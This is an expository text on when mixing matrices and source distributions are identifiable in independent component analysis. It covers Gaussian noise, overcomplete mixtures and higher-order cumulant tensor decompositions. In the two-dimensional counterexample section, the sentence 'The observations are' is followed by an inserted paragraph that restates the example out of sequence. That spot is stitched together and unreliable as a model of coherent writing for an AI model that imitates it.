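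Recovering the whole non-Gaussian subspace from samples takes a further condition. If only one direction in the subspace is far from Gaussian, an algorithm may find that direction and miss the others. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis using Entropy Methods* (2018) therefore requires every direction in the subspace to be sufficiently far from Gaussian.

### Gaussian noise as extra sources

So far the Gaussian sources have taken up dimensions of their own. Measurement noise usually does not, and the model becomes

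x = As + e,

where e is Gaussian, independent of the sources, and has an unknown covariance matrix Σ. We can factor any covariance matrix as Σ = BBᵀ, so (taking its mean as zero) e has the same distribution as Bv, where the entries of v are independent standard Gaussians. The noise is then nothing more than up to n extra Gaussian sources, with the columns of B as their directions.

This gives up to m + n columns in n dimensions, so Comon's theorem does not apply, but the splitting theorem does. If a column of B is collinear with a column of A, Forré merges the two, which adds independent Gaussian noise to the source. By Cramér's theorem the merged source is still non-Gaussian, and its direction is unchanged. So A is identifiable under Gaussian noise of any covariance, as long as every source is non-Gaussian and no two columns of A are collinear.

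Requiring every source to be non-Gaussian is slightly stronger than the condition for the noiseless case, which allowed one Gaussian source. It is needed because a Gaussian source cannot be distinguished from Gaussian noise of unknown covariance.

Recovering A also requires different algorithms. With Gaussian noise, the covariance of x is AAᵀ + Σ, so whitening the data no longer makes the mixing matrix orthogonal, and the argument behind FastICA no longer holds. Cumulants of order three and higher are still usable because Gaussian noise adds nothing to them.

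*Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (2020) proves identifiability when the noise distribution is unknown and need not be Gaussian, provided the noise is independent across coordinates and the sources meet further conditions.

### Non-Gaussian and Gaussian-free sources

Noise affects the identifiability of the mixing matrix less than that of the rest of the model. Davies (2004), in *Identifiability issues in noisy ICA*, showed that the noise covariance is only partly identifiable, and therefore questioned how well certain maximum-likelihood algorithms would perform.

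The difficulty appears even with one source and one observation. Let x = s + e, where s is a fair coin with values +1 and −1 and e is Gaussian noise of variance 1. We could also move half the noise variance into the source, making it a coin plus a Gaussian of variance 1/2, or move all of it and treat the observation as noiseless. The distribution of x is the same in every case, and the source is always non-Gaussian, so assuming non-Gaussian sources does not help us choose between these descriptions.

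Forré resolves this with a stricter condition. A random variable is Gaussian-free if it does not have the same distribution as y + g for any independent y and g with g Gaussian and not constant. The coin is Gaussian-free, and the coin plus noise is not. For many distributions the condition is easy to check:

- Adding an independent Gaussian spreads a variable over the whole real line. Any variable that is bounded, even on one side only, is therefore Gaussian-free, which covers coins, uniform variables and exponential variables.
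- If a variable contains a Gaussian part of variance σ², its characteristic function is at most exp(−σ²t²/2) in absolute value. For a Laplace variable, a common model of sparse data, the characteristic function is 1/(1 + b²t²), where b sets the scale. This shrinks far too slowly to satisfy that bound for any σ > 0, so the variable is Gaussian-free.

Forré's theorem requires the columns of A to be linearly independent, so there can be no more sources than observations. Suppose As + e and Br + f have the same distribution, where the sources in s and in r are independent, non-constant and Gaussian-free, and e and f are Gaussian noise independent of s and r respectively. Then A and B agree up to the order and scale of their columns, the source distributions agree up to order, scale and a constant shift, and the noise covariances are equal.

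The splitting theorem has already matched the columns. Because they are linearly independent, some matrix undoes A, and applying it to x isolates one source at a time:

source + Gaussian = matching source + another Gaussian,

where the equality is one of distributions and the matching source has been rescaled. If the two Gaussians have different variances, then the source on the side with less noise must itself contain a Gaussian part to make up the difference. Gaussian-free sources have no such part. The variances are therefore equal, and the two sources have the same distribution apart from a shift.

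If the sources in s are Gaussian-free but those in r need not be, each source in r may contain an extra Gaussian part, and the noise f is smaller by exactly what these parts contribute. This makes Davies's "partly" precise for such mixtures, because the data leave at most m of the n(n+1)/2 numbers in the noise covariance undetermined, one variance per source. The extra Gaussian parts also change the column lengths. In the coin example, moving all the noise into the source doubles its variance, so rescaling the source to unit variance makes its column √2 times as long.

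Forré proves that every random variable is the sum of a Gaussian-free part and an independent Gaussian part, and that this split is unique up to a shift. We can therefore make any sources fit the theorem by moving their Gaussian parts into the noise and dropping any source that was entirely Gaussian. But this is a convention, and it can misdescribe the real process. For example, if a physical signal clusters around −1 and +1 with a Gaussian spread, the recovered source is exactly −1 or +1, and the spread becomes part of the noise.

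The condition is unnecessary when the Gaussian noise occupies only the dimensions that the sources leave over, as in the model of Risk and colleagues. In that model, we can compute the non-Gaussian sources exactly, including any Gaussian parts they have. However, the identifiability theorem in their paper is worded too broadly, because it allows the competing description to have any Gaussian noise. A source that is the sum of a coin flip and a Gaussian is then a counterexample.

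### Separating Gaussian sources by how they change

All these limits apply when we know only the distribution of a single observation x. Data often include more information, such as the time or place of each measurement, which can be enough to separate even purely Gaussian sources.

Suppose the same matrix mixes two Gaussian sources in two environments. Both sources have variance 1 in environment 1, while in environment 2 the first has variance 4 and the second still has variance 1. After whitening with the covariance from environment 1, the data from that environment form a round cloud, which doesn't reveal the source directions. The same transformation turns the data from environment 2 into an ellipse whose long axis is the direction of the first source. In general, the covariance in each environment is AΛAᵀ, where A is the mixing matrix and Λ is the diagonal matrix of that environment's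 source variances, and a rotation that fits one environment will usually not fit the next. If both variances had risen to 4, the second cloud would also have been round and would not have revealed the source directions.

*Independent Vector Analysis* (2013) shows that sources with structure across samples cannot be separated if and only if two of them are Gaussian and their covariance matrices across the samples are proportional. This condition covers both changes in variance and correlation over time. For example, a slowly drifting Gaussian signal and a rapidly fluctuating one can have the same distribution at any single instant, but the covariance between x now and x a moment later distinguishes them. *Disentangling Identifiable Features from Noisy Data with Structured Nonlinear ICA* (2021) combines earlier results to show that Gaussian sources can be separated even after smooth, invertible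 nonlinear mixing if their autocovariances (covariances with their own past) all differ and there is no noise.

Two environments can be enough for identifiability, but *Separation Is a Riesz Energy* (Bi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) shows that two are a poor choice when there are many sources. The paper describes each of n Gaussian sources by its profile, the list of its variances in the K environments, scaled to average one. If two sources have scaled variances p and q in an environment, the average of (p − q)²/(pq) over the environments measures how much information each sample gives about a rotation that mixes the pair. For a given source, let E be the sum of the reciprocals of these averages over all the other sources. With N samples in all, no method that returns orthogonal directions can guarantee an expected squared error in that source's direction below a constant times E/(N + E), even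 when the whitening is known.

The number of environments matters because it sets how much room the profiles have. With two environments, the scaling leaves one free number per profile, so n profiles have to share an interval, where neighbours are about 1/n apart. Their squared distance is about 1/n², and E grows as n². Three environments spread the profiles over a plane and four over a volume, where close neighbours no longer dominate the total. For evenly spread profiles, Bi and colleagues obtain these orders of growth:

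| Environments | Samples needed | Samples proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | n² | n³ |
| 3 | n log n | n² |
| 4 | n | n^(5/3) |

The table's lower bounds and proved sufficient amounts still differ, so it does not show exactly how much data four environments require. Going from two environments to four reduces the lower bound by a factor of order n. Beyond four, the lower bound stays at order n, though the proved sufficient amount keeps falling.

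The new environments also have to differ in new ways. If the variances in eight environments all depend on one setting, such as a volume knob that affects each source to a different degree, the profiles may still lie along a line. In that case E grows as fast as with two environments.

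## How many sources can be identified from fewer observed dimensions?

When there are more sources than observed dimensions, A has no inverse and no linear unmixing can separate all the sources, but A may still be identifiable. Jan Eriksson and Visa Koivunen proved in 2004 that if no source is Gaussian or constant, A is identifiable exactly when no two of its columns are collinear. Most of this result follows directly from the splitting theorem, because A₁ is all of A when there are no Gaussian sources.

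### No ceiling without Gaussian sources

The theorem sets no upper limit on m. Two observed coordinates are enough to determine the directions of a thousand non-Gaussian sources, as long as no two of the directions are collinear. (One coordinate is not enough, since in one dimension all columns are collinear.)

Suppose three fair coins, each +1 or −1, enter two observations along the columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that x = (s₁ + s₃, s₂ + s₃). The possible observations are the point (0, 0) and the six corners of a hexagon. The sides of the hexagon are parallel to the three columns, just as the sides of the parallelogram were parallel to the columns for two uniform sources. With m coins and no collinear columns, the outermost observations form a polygon with 2m sides, one parallel pair for each column. Reading the columns off this polygon would take a lot of data, though, because each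 corner appears only when all the coins fall in one particular way, which for 20 coins has a probability of about one in a million.

The condition on collinear columns cannot be dropped, because sources with collinear columns merge into one. Eriksson (2004), in *Contributions to Theory and Algorithms of Independent Component Analysis and Signal Separation*, points out that a Poisson, gamma or Cauchy variable has the same distribution as a sum of any number of independent variables. If collinear columns were allowed, the data therefore could not distinguish one such source from several. With collinear columns excluded, the theorem identifies the number of sources, m, as well as A.

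The proof of Comon's theorem used an inverse matrix to connect the two source vectors. With fewer observed dimensions than sources, the mixing matrix has no inverse, so the proof compares the two characteristic functions, as for the splitting theorem. Eriksson and Koivunen extend their result to complex-valued sources in *Complex Random Vectors and ICA Models*, where they first project everything to two dimensions. To test a column b₁ of B that is not collinear with any column of A, they look for a 2-by-n matrix C such that Cb₁ is not collinear with the image of any other column of either matrix.

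Such a C always exists. Reorder the coordinates so that the first coordinate of b₁ is not zero, and rescale every column so that its first coordinate is 0 or 1. Let C map each vector x to (x₁, β·x) for some vector β. The image of b₁ can be collinear with the non-zero image of another column d only if d also starts with 1 and β is perpendicular to b₁ − d. Each such d rules out one hyperplane of choices for β, and finitely many hyperplanes cannot fill the space, so some β avoids them all.

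After the projection, the proof of the Darmois–Skitovich theorem still works, and the logarithm of the characteristic function of b₁'s source is again a polynomial near zero. The number of sources affects only the bound on its degree. In Forré's version, which takes the differences directly in n dimensions, the bound is m + k − 2 when A has m columns and B has k. By Marcinkiewicz's theorem, the source must be Gaussian however large the bound is, so no such column b₁ can exist if none of the sources are Gaussian.

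### One Gaussian source

A square mixing matrix can still be identified when one source is Gaussian, because the other columns fix that source's direction. Some overcomplete matrices can also be identified with one Gaussian source, and Wang and Seigal determined exactly which ones in a 2024 preprint, whose 2026 version was published in *Bernoulli*. Eriksson had concluded that an overcomplete mixture can't be identified if it has any Gaussian source, which holds for two observed dimensions but not in general.

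For a column a, the n-by-n matrix aaᵀ has the product of the k-th and l-th coordinates of a in row k and column l. It has rank one. Suppose that no two columns of A are collinear. Wang and Seigal's theorem is that A is identifiable, whichever single source is Gaussian and whatever the others are, if and only if the span of

a₁a₁ᵀ, a₂a₂ᵀ, …, aₘaₘᵀ

contains no matrix bbᵀ except those for which b is collinear with a column of A. (The competing description may have at most m sources, and must have as many Gaussian sources as the original.)

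Only second powers of the columns appear, even though ICA relies on higher cumulants, because the higher cumulants have already determined every column except the Gaussian one, by the splitting theorem. A Gaussian source adds nothing to the higher cumulants, so they contain no direct information about its column.

To derive the condition, let sₘ be a standard Gaussian and let Br be a competing description with its own standard Gaussian rₘ. After we match up the non-Gaussian columns, A and B can differ only in the last column, which is aₘ in one and b in the other. With ψⱼ and χⱼ for the logarithms of the characteristic functions of sⱼ and rⱼ, equating the two descriptions gives

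Σ [ψⱼ(aⱼ·t) − χⱼ(aⱼ·t)] = ½(aₘ·t)² − ½(b·t)²,

where the sum runs over the m − 1 non-Gaussian sources. Taking differences again shows that each ψⱼ − χⱼ is a polynomial near zero. We need this step because a source without a variance has no quadratic term of its own, and only the difference between the two sources is sure to have one. Write that quadratic term as −½λⱼu². Since (a·t)² = tᵀaaᵀt, comparing the quadratic terms on the two sides gives

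bbᵀ = aₘaₘᵀ + Σ λⱼaⱼaⱼᵀ.

If the span contains no such bbᵀ apart from the obvious ones, b has to be collinear with aₘ, and A is identifiable.

Conversely, any unwanted bbᵀ in the span leads to a counterexample. Because bbᵀ is positive semidefinite, at least one of its coefficients is positive. We make the corresponding source the Gaussian one and rescale b so that this coefficient is 1. For each of the other sources, we start with the same non-Gaussian variable in both descriptions, then add an independent Gaussian of variance λⱼ to sⱼ if λⱼ is positive, or of variance |λⱼ| to rⱼ if it is negative. As and Br then have the same distribution, because these differences in Gaussian variance compensate for the change in the direction of the last column.

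The theorem agrees with Comon's when A is square and invertible. In coordinates where the columns of A are the standard basis vectors, the span consists of the diagonal matrices. A diagonal matrix of rank one has a single non-zero entry, so b must be collinear with one of the columns.

### A counterexample in two dimensions

The smallest overcomplete case already fails. Take the columns from the coin example, a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (0, 1) and a₃ = (1, 1), and let the third source be Gaussian. Wang and Seigal replace a₃ by b = (1, 2). The matrix bbᵀ has rows (1, 2) and (2, 4), and

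bbᵀ = −a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ + 2a₃a₃ᵀ.

For instance, the top left entry is −1 + 0 + 2 = 1 and the bottom right entry is 0 + 2 + 2 = 4.

To turn this into two descriptions of the same data, let p and q be exponential variables with mean one, let g and h be standard Gaussians, and let all four be independent. The two source vectors are

s = (p, q − g + h, g + h) with columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1)
r = (p + g, q, h) with columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 2).

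The entries of r are clearly independent. So are those of s, because the sum and the difference of two independent standard Gaussians are independent. In each vector, only the last entry is Gaussian. The observations are

Two observed mixtures of three independent sources may not determine the mixing matrix, even if only one source is Gaussian. Let p, q, g and h be independent, with p and q non-Gaussian and g and h Gaussian with equal variance. Then s = (p, q − g + h, g + h) and r = (p + g, q, h) each have independent components, because g + h and h − g are independent. If A has columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and B has columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 2), then As = (p + (g + h), (q − g + h) + (g + h)) = (p + g + h, q + 2h) and Br = ((p + g) + h, q + 2h) = (p + g + h, q + 2h). The observations are identical, but reordering and rescaling the columns of A cannot produce B.

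These agree in every observation, so no amount of data can determine whether the Gaussian source enters along (1, 1) or (1, 2).

There is nothing special about (1, 2). For any t > 0, the vector b = (1, t) satisfies

bbᵀ = (1 − t)a₁a₁ᵀ + (t² − t)a₂a₂ᵀ + t·a₃a₃ᵀ,

so with suitable sources the Gaussian column could point anywhere strictly between the two axes. In fact, any three non-collinear columns in the plane give three matrices that span all the symmetric 2-by-2 matrices. In two dimensions, therefore, Eriksson's verdict holds for every overcomplete A.

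The counterexample depends on the second entry of s, which is an exponential variable plus a Gaussian of variance 2. If the first two sources were plain exponentials, they would have no Gaussian component, and we could treat the third source as noise with covariance a₃a₃ᵀ. Forré's theorem would then apply, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) are linearly independent. It implies that any other description can only move Gaussian variance from the noise into the first two sources. But subtracting a positive multiple of a₁a₁ᵀ or a₂a₂ᵀ from a₃a₃ᵀ never gives a covariance matrix, so no variance can be moved and the direction (1, 1) is determined. Wang and Seigal's condition covers the worst case. When a matrix fails it, some choice of sources makes the Gaussian column ambiguous, but other choices may not.

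### How many sources a typical matrix can have

More dimensions leave more room. With n = 4, take six columns: the four standard basis vectors, (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1). Wang and Seigal checked by computer algebra that this matrix meets their condition, but we can also do it by hand. Suppose that bbᵀ is in the span, with coefficients λ₅ and λ₆ for the last two columns. The basis vectors affect only the diagonal, so the entries off the diagonal require

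b₁b₂ = b₁b₃ = λ₅,  b₂b₄ = b₃b₄ = λ₆,  b₂b₃ = λ₅ + λ₆,  b₁b₄ = 0.

By the last equation, b₁ or b₄ is zero. If b₄ = 0, then λ₆ = 0 and b₁b₂ = b₁b₃ = b₂b₃. If these products are zero, b lies along a basis vector. Otherwise b₁ = b₂ = b₃, and b is a multiple of (1, 1, 1, 0). Similarly, if b₁ = 0, b lies along a basis vector or is a multiple of (0, 1, 1, 1). So b must be a multiple of one of the six columns, and four observed dimensions can identify these columns even if one source is Gaussian.

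Six is also the general limit for n = 4. Wang and Seigal show that a generic A is identifiable if m is at most n(n−1)/2. They prove this by counting equations. A symmetric n-by-n matrix has n(n+1)/2 free entries, and the m matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ generically span m of those dimensions. For bbᵀ to lie in the span, b must therefore satisfy n(n+1)/2 − m quadratic equations. The length of b doesn't matter, so b has only n − 1 free coordinates. When m ≤ n(n−1)/2, there are more equations than unknowns, and for generic columns the only solutions are the m columns themselves.

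With one more source, the numbers of equations and unknowns are equal. Such a system generically has 2ⁿ⁻¹ solutions if b may have complex entries. The columns of A account for m of these, and A is identifiable only if none of the others is real. Non-real solutions come in conjugate pairs, so if the number of other solutions is odd, at least one is real and A is not identifiable. If the number is even, they may all be non-real. Whether it is odd or even depends on n modulo 4.

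| n | n(n−1)/2 | m = n(n−1)/2 + 1 | Complex solutions | Left over | Generic A with this m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | identifiable |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | identifiable |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 1 | not identifiable |
| 5 | 10 | 11 | 16 | 5 | not identifiable |
| 6 | 15 | 16 | 32 | 16 | depends on A |
| 10 | 45 | 46 | 512 | 466 | depends on A |

With n(n−1)/2 + 1 sources, the columns of A account for all the solutions when n is 2 or 3, so a generic A is still identifiable. For n ≥ 4, a generic A is never identifiable if n leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4. If the remainder is 2 or 3, a randomly drawn A is identifiable with probability strictly between 0 and 1.

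When the number of sources exceeds n(n−1)/2 by two or more, there are fewer equations than unknowns, so there are infinitely many complex solutions. Wang and Seigal prove that for a generic A, at least one unwanted solution is real. Ten observed dimensions are therefore enough for 45 sources, may or may not be enough for 46, and are generically too few for 47.

This ceiling applies only to the column of the Gaussian source. With 47 sources in ten dimensions, one of them Gaussian, the splitting theorem still determines the other 46 columns, and the same holds however many sources there are. In the two-dimensional counterexample, (1, 0) and (0, 1) appear in both matrices and only the third column changes. The ceiling can be ignored if the Gaussian source is treated as noise, but it matters if the whole of A is needed, for example because its entries represent causal effects between variables.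 With a second Gaussian source, the Gaussian columns can't be identified even below the ceiling, because the two sources can be rotated as in the square case.

### Matrices that are not typical

Results for generic matrices can fail on a set of measure zero, which includes some simple matrices. Any three columns in the same plane reproduce the two-dimensional counterexample there, whatever the other columns are. A matrix with the columns (1, 0, …, 0), (0, 1, 0, …, 0) and (1, 1, 0, …, 0) is therefore not identifiable in Wang and Seigal's sense, even if n is large and m is far below the ceiling. Sparse or highly structured mixing matrices can easily contain three such columns.

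Matrices close to these are also difficult in practice. In three dimensions, the columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, t) form an invertible matrix A for every nonzero t, so A is identifiable with one Gaussian source, but this fails at t = 0. When t is nonzero but very small, a finite sample will hardly distinguish A from the matrix with t = 0.

Some carefully chosen matrices are identifiable even though they have more columns than the generic limit. Wang and Seigal give an example with eight columns in four dimensions, two above the limit. They show that identifiable matrices exist for every m up to 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 512 for n = 10. It is an open question whether any exist for larger m.

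### Identifying the distributions of the sources

Even when no source is Gaussian and A is identifiable, the distributions of the sources may not be. Eriksson and Koivunen give an example with four sources and the columns (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). Here

a₃a₃ᵀ + a₄a₄ᵀ = 2a₁a₁ᵀ + 2a₂a₂ᵀ,

so a Gaussian part of variance 1 in each of the last two sources has the same effect on the observations as a Gaussian part of variance 2 in each of the first two. All four columns are determined, but we cannot tell which sources contain the Gaussian parts.

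This cannot happen if the matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ are linearly independent, because any transfer of variance between sources would then change the covariance of x. By a theorem in Eriksson's thesis, the distribution of x determines the distribution of every source up to shift and scale if these matrices are linearly independent and the sources are non-Gaussian with characteristic functions that are never zero. For a generic A, the matrices are linearly independent as long as m is at most n(n+1)/2, which allows up to 55 sources in ten dimensions.

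## How do higher-order cumulants determine the mixing matrix?

The identifiability theorems rely on comparing characteristic functions at every point near zero, which an algorithm can't do directly. Cumulants reduce the problem to finite lists of numbers. For two uniform sources, a few fourth-order cumulants were enough to find the missing rotation. When there are more sources than dimensions, the cumulants of a single order can still determine every column of A, as long as the number of sources doesn't exceed a limit that depends on the order.

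### The cumulant formula

Recall that log φₓ(t) is the sum of the terms ψⱼ(aⱼ·t), one for each source. The order-r term in the expansion of ψⱼ(aⱼ·t) is κᵣ(sⱼ)(i aⱼ·t)ʳ/r!, so the order-r part of log φₓ is iʳ/r! times the polynomial

κᵣ(s₁)(a₁·t)ʳ + … + κᵣ(sₘ)(aₘ·t)ʳ.

Apart from counting factors, its coefficients are the joint cumulants of the coordinates of x. We can arrange these in a tensor of order r, an array of numbers with r indices, whose entry at (k₁, …, kᵣ) is the joint cumulant of those r coordinates. For a column a, let a^(⊗r) be the tensor whose entry at (k₁, …, kᵣ) is the product of the same coordinates of a. Then

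κᵣ(x) = κᵣ(s₁) a₁^(⊗r) + … + κᵣ(sₘ) aₘ^(⊗r).

At order two, the cumulant tensor is the covariance matrix. Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025) derive the formula differently in *Beyond independent component analysis*. They start from the cumulant tensor of independent sources, which is diagonal, meaning that it is zero wherever two indices differ. Mixing multiplies this tensor by A along each of its r indices.

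A tensor has rank one if it is an outer product of r vectors, such as a^(⊗r). The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of rank-one tensors that add up to it, and a sum with that many terms is called a CP decomposition. The cumulant formula is a CP decomposition of κᵣ(x). If it is the only one, decomposing κᵣ(x) gives the columns of A up to order and scale.

### Why order three succeeds where order two fails

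Covariance cannot detect a rotation of the sources, but third cumulants often can. Take two sources with columns (1, 0) and (0, 1) and third cumulants of 1. With t = (u, v), the third-order polynomial is u³ + v³, and rotating the columns by 45 degrees changes it to (u³ + 3uv²)/√2. *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* draws the same contrast in general: every matrix of rank two or more is a sum of rank-one matrices in many ways, but for three-way arrays the sum is often unique. (*A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) covers arrays that need not be symmetric.)

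The extra index is what makes the difference. Multiplying κ₃(x) by a vector t along one index leaves the matrix

M(t) = Σ κ₃(sⱼ)(aⱼ·t) aⱼaⱼᵀ.

Changing t changes the weights on the same rank-one matrices, much as changing the environment did for Gaussian sources with changing variances. If A is invertible and no third cumulant is zero, the columns of A are eigenvectors of M(t)M(u)⁻¹, with eigenvalues (aⱼ·t)/(aⱼ·u). For almost every t and u, these eigenvalues are distinct, so each eigenvector is unique up to scale, and any other decomposition into n terms must have the same columns. This argument does not cover overcomplete mixtures, because an n-by-n matrix has at most n linearly independent eigenvectors.

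### Kruskal's condition

In 1977, Joseph Kruskal proved a uniqueness theorem that allows more terms than dimensions. It depends on the k-rank of the columns, the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent. If no two columns are collinear, the k-rank is at least two, and a generic n-by-m matrix with m at least n has k-rank n.

Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, state the theorem for tensors of any order r ≥ 3. For a cumulant tensor with m non-zero terms, whose columns have k-rank k, the decomposition is unique if

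2m ≤ r(k − 1) + 1.

With n = 10 and generic columns, the right-hand side at order four is 4 × 9 + 1 = 37, so the theorem guarantees uniqueness for up to 18 sources. (No efficient algorithm is known for finding the decomposition in all the cases that the theorem covers, according to *An efficient uniqueness theorem for overcomplete tensor decomposition* (2024).)

Lovitz and Petrov's proof starts with two decompositions of the same tensor, each with at most m terms. Subtracting one from the other gives a list of at most 2m rank-one tensors that sum to zero. They prove that if such a list is short enough compared with the dimensions its vectors span, it splits into two groups whose spans have only zero in common. Each group must therefore sum to zero. Repeated splitting leaves pairs containing one term from each decomposition, so the two decompositions are the same. *Border rank=rank for Kruskal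 tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) gives a more geometric proof, which multiplies the tensor by vectors perpendicular to many of the columns so that only a few terms remain.

The k-rank can make Kruskal's condition too strict, because it depends entirely on the worst set of columns. Take the earlier matrix with six columns in four dimensions, and let the source for its last column, (0, 1, 1, 1), be Gaussian. The order-four tensor then contains the four standard basis vectors and (1, 1, 1, 0). Four of these five columns lie in a three-dimensional subspace, so the k-rank is 3 and Kruskal's condition would require 10 ≤ 9. Wang and Seigal cite Kruskal for the uniqueness of this decomposition, but it follows from Lovitz and Petrov's stronger theorem instead. That theorem requires

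2p ≤ r(d − 1) + 1

for every set of p ≥ 2 columns, where d is the dimension of their span. The four columns in question have p = 4 and d = 3, which gives 8 ≤ 9, and all five together give 10 ≤ 13. The remaining sets pass as well.

Grouping several indices into one can also extend Kruskal's theorem. For example, an order-five tensor becomes a three-way array with terms built from aⱼ, aⱼ^(⊗2) and aⱼ^(⊗2). In ten dimensions, the squares of generic columns have a k-rank of up to 55, which raises the number of sources the theorem covers from 23 to 59. Grouping gives no improvement at order four.

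### How many sources generic columns allow

The number of distinct entries in the cumulant tensor limits how many sources can be identified. A symmetric tensor of order r in n dimensions has C(n + r − 1, r) distinct entries, where C is the binomial coefficient. Each source adds n unknowns, since its cumulant can be absorbed into the length of its column in the mixing matrix. A decomposition with more unknowns than entries cannot be unique (Comon and De Lathauwer, 2009, in the *Handbook of Blind Source Separation, Independent Component Analysis and Applications*).

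Nearly everything below this limit works for generic columns. Chiantini, Ottaviani and Vannieuwenhoven (2015), in *On generic identifiability of symmetric tensors of subgeneric rank*, completed the proof that for r ≥ 3 a generic symmetric tensor of rank m has a unique decomposition whenever

m < C(n + r − 1, r)/n,

with three exceptions:

- order 3, n = 6 and m = 9;
- order 4, n = 4 and m = 8;
- order 6, n = 3 and m = 9.

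In each exception, m is the largest value that the inequality allows, and there are exactly two decompositions. The theorem's count includes decompositions with complex columns, so the second one may not be a possible mixing matrix.

For n = 10 at order four, 715 distinct entries divided by 10 is 71.5, which allows 71 sources. The numbers for other orders, again with generic columns in ten dimensions, are:

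| Order | Distinct entries | Kruskal | Kruskal with grouped indices | Generic theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 220 | 14 | 14 | 21 |
| 4 | 715 | 18 | 18 | 71 |
| 5 | 2,002 | 23 | 59 | 200 |
| 6 | 5,005 | 27 | 81 | 500 |

At order three in ten dimensions, 220/10 is exactly 22, and the theorem covers only smaller numbers of sources. *The Hitchhiker guide to: Secant Varieties and Tensor Decomposition* (2018) reports a proof by Francesco Galuppi and Massimiliano Mella that the decomposition is almost never unique for a tensor of generic rank. The exceptions are seven sources in three dimensions at order five, five sources in four dimensions at order three, and odd orders in two dimensions. Third-order cumulants are therefore not enough to identify a mixture of 22 sources in ten dimensions.

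Kruskal's condition allows fewer columns than the generic theorem, but it is still useful because it can show that a particular matrix is identifiable. The generic theorem shows only that the unidentifiable matrices have measure zero, and some of these have very few columns. For instance, fourth-order cumulants do not identify a matrix with three columns in the same plane, whatever the number of dimensions.

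### Three sources in the plane

In two dimensions, a cumulant tensor of order r has only r + 1 distinct entries, one for each number of copies of x₂ among its r arguments. Three sources have six unknowns, a direction and a cumulant for each source. The fourth-order tensor has only five distinct entries, so a continuous family of solutions fits them.

The columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) illustrate this. If the three sources have the same fourth cumulant, their polynomial is a multiple of

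u⁴ + v⁴ + (u + v)⁴ = [(u − v)⁴ + (u + 2v)⁴ + (2u + v)⁴]/9.

The columns (1, −1)/√3, (1, 2)/√3 and (2, 1)/√3 therefore give the same order-four tensor. If the sources are three fair coins, the covariance matrices agree as well, because

u² + v² + (u + v)² = [(u − v)² + (u + 2v)² + (2u + v)²]/3.

For coins the third cumulants are zero, so nothing up to order five distinguishes the two matrices. The sixth cumulant of x₁ finally does: it is 32 for the original columns and about 39.1 for the others. (This example is especially unfavourable, since whitening makes the three columns equally spaced.)

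For less symmetric columns, adding the covariance matrix to the order-four tensor still does not help, because the matrix brings three more entries but also three more unknowns, the variances.

At order five the numbers of entries and unknowns are equal, and a method that James Joseph Sylvester published in 1851 finds the solution. Write c₀, …, c₅ for the fifth-order cumulants of x, with cₗ the one containing l copies of x₂. A source with column (α, β) contributes a multiple of α^(5−l)βˡ to cₗ, which is a geometric sequence in l. A sum of three geometric sequences obeys a recurrence

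q₀cₗ + q₁cₗ₊₁ + q₂cₗ₊₂ + q₃cₗ₊₃ = 0,

where the cubic q₀α³ + q₁α²β + q₂αβ² + q₃β³ is zero at each of the three columns. Order five provides this equation for l = 0, 1 and 2. Three equations are enough to determine the four coefficients up to scale, and the roots of the cubic give the directions of the columns.

If the three fifth cumulants are all 1, our example has c = (2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2). The equations then give q₀ = q₃ = 0 and q₂ = −q₁, so the cubic is a multiple of αβ(α − β). It is zero when α = 0, β = 0 or α = β, corresponding to the directions (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Fourth-order cumulants would give only two equations, which are too few to determine the cubic up to scale.

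The argument works for any three columns, as long as no two are collinear and the sources' fifth cumulants are non-zero. *On the length of binary forms* (Reznick, 2010) shows that in two dimensions, a decomposition of an order-r tensor into m terms is unique whenever m ≤ (r + 1)/2. The odd cumulants of symmetric sources, such as coins, are zero, so these sources need order six. A single cumulant tensor could also determine the columns for a thousand sources in two dimensions, but it would need an order of at least 1,999.

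When the sources are skewed, combining third- and fourth-order cumulants can determine more columns of the mixing matrix than either order alone. The third-order cumulants give one equation for the same cubic and the fourth-order cumulants give two, so together they generically determine three columns.

### When a cumulant vanishes

If a source's r-th cumulant is zero, its column does not appear in the order-r cumulant tensor. The decomposition into the remaining columns may still be unique, and the tensor does not show that one is missing. Suppose three sources are mixed into two dimensions, where two are coins and the third is the three-valued source with zero excess kurtosis. Decomposing the order-four tensor gives the columns for the two coins but misses the third, just as it would if the third source were Gaussian. The third source's order-six cumulant is −6, so all three columns appear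 at that order.

With as many observations as sources, A can still be identified when one column is missing from the cumulant tensor, because the whitened columns are orthogonal and the others determine its direction. Comon's theorem allows one Gaussian source for the same reason. Ribot and colleagues show that, for whitened data, the cumulant tensor of order r ≥ 3 identifies A if and only if at most one source has a zero r-th cumulant.

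An overcomplete mixture has no such orthogonality, so Wang and Seigal use the covariance matrix instead, for a mixture with one Gaussian source. The order-four tensor gives the other m − 1 columns, and the covariance matrix then adds one new direction to the span of their matrices aⱼaⱼᵀ. If A meets their identifiability condition, the only new rank-one matrices in the enlarged span are multiples of the one for the missing column. This step doesn't require the missing source to be Gaussian, so it also recovers the column of a non-Gaussian source with zero kurtosis. For generic columns in ten dimensions, it works for up to 45 sources, one of which may have zero kurtosis. Three sources in the plane never meet the condition, so the step fails for them.

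Higher-order cumulants recover the columns even if several sources have zero kurtosis. When no columns are collinear, the k-rank is at least two, and Kruskal's condition holds at every order from 2m − 1 upwards. The cumulant tensor at each of these orders therefore has a unique decomposition into the columns of the sources whose cumulants of that order are non-zero. A non-Gaussian source with moments of every order has infinitely many non-zero cumulants, so its column appears in some of these tensors. This proves Eriksson and Koivunen's theorem for such sources using only cumulants, although the orders needed may be very high.

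### Derivatives away from zero

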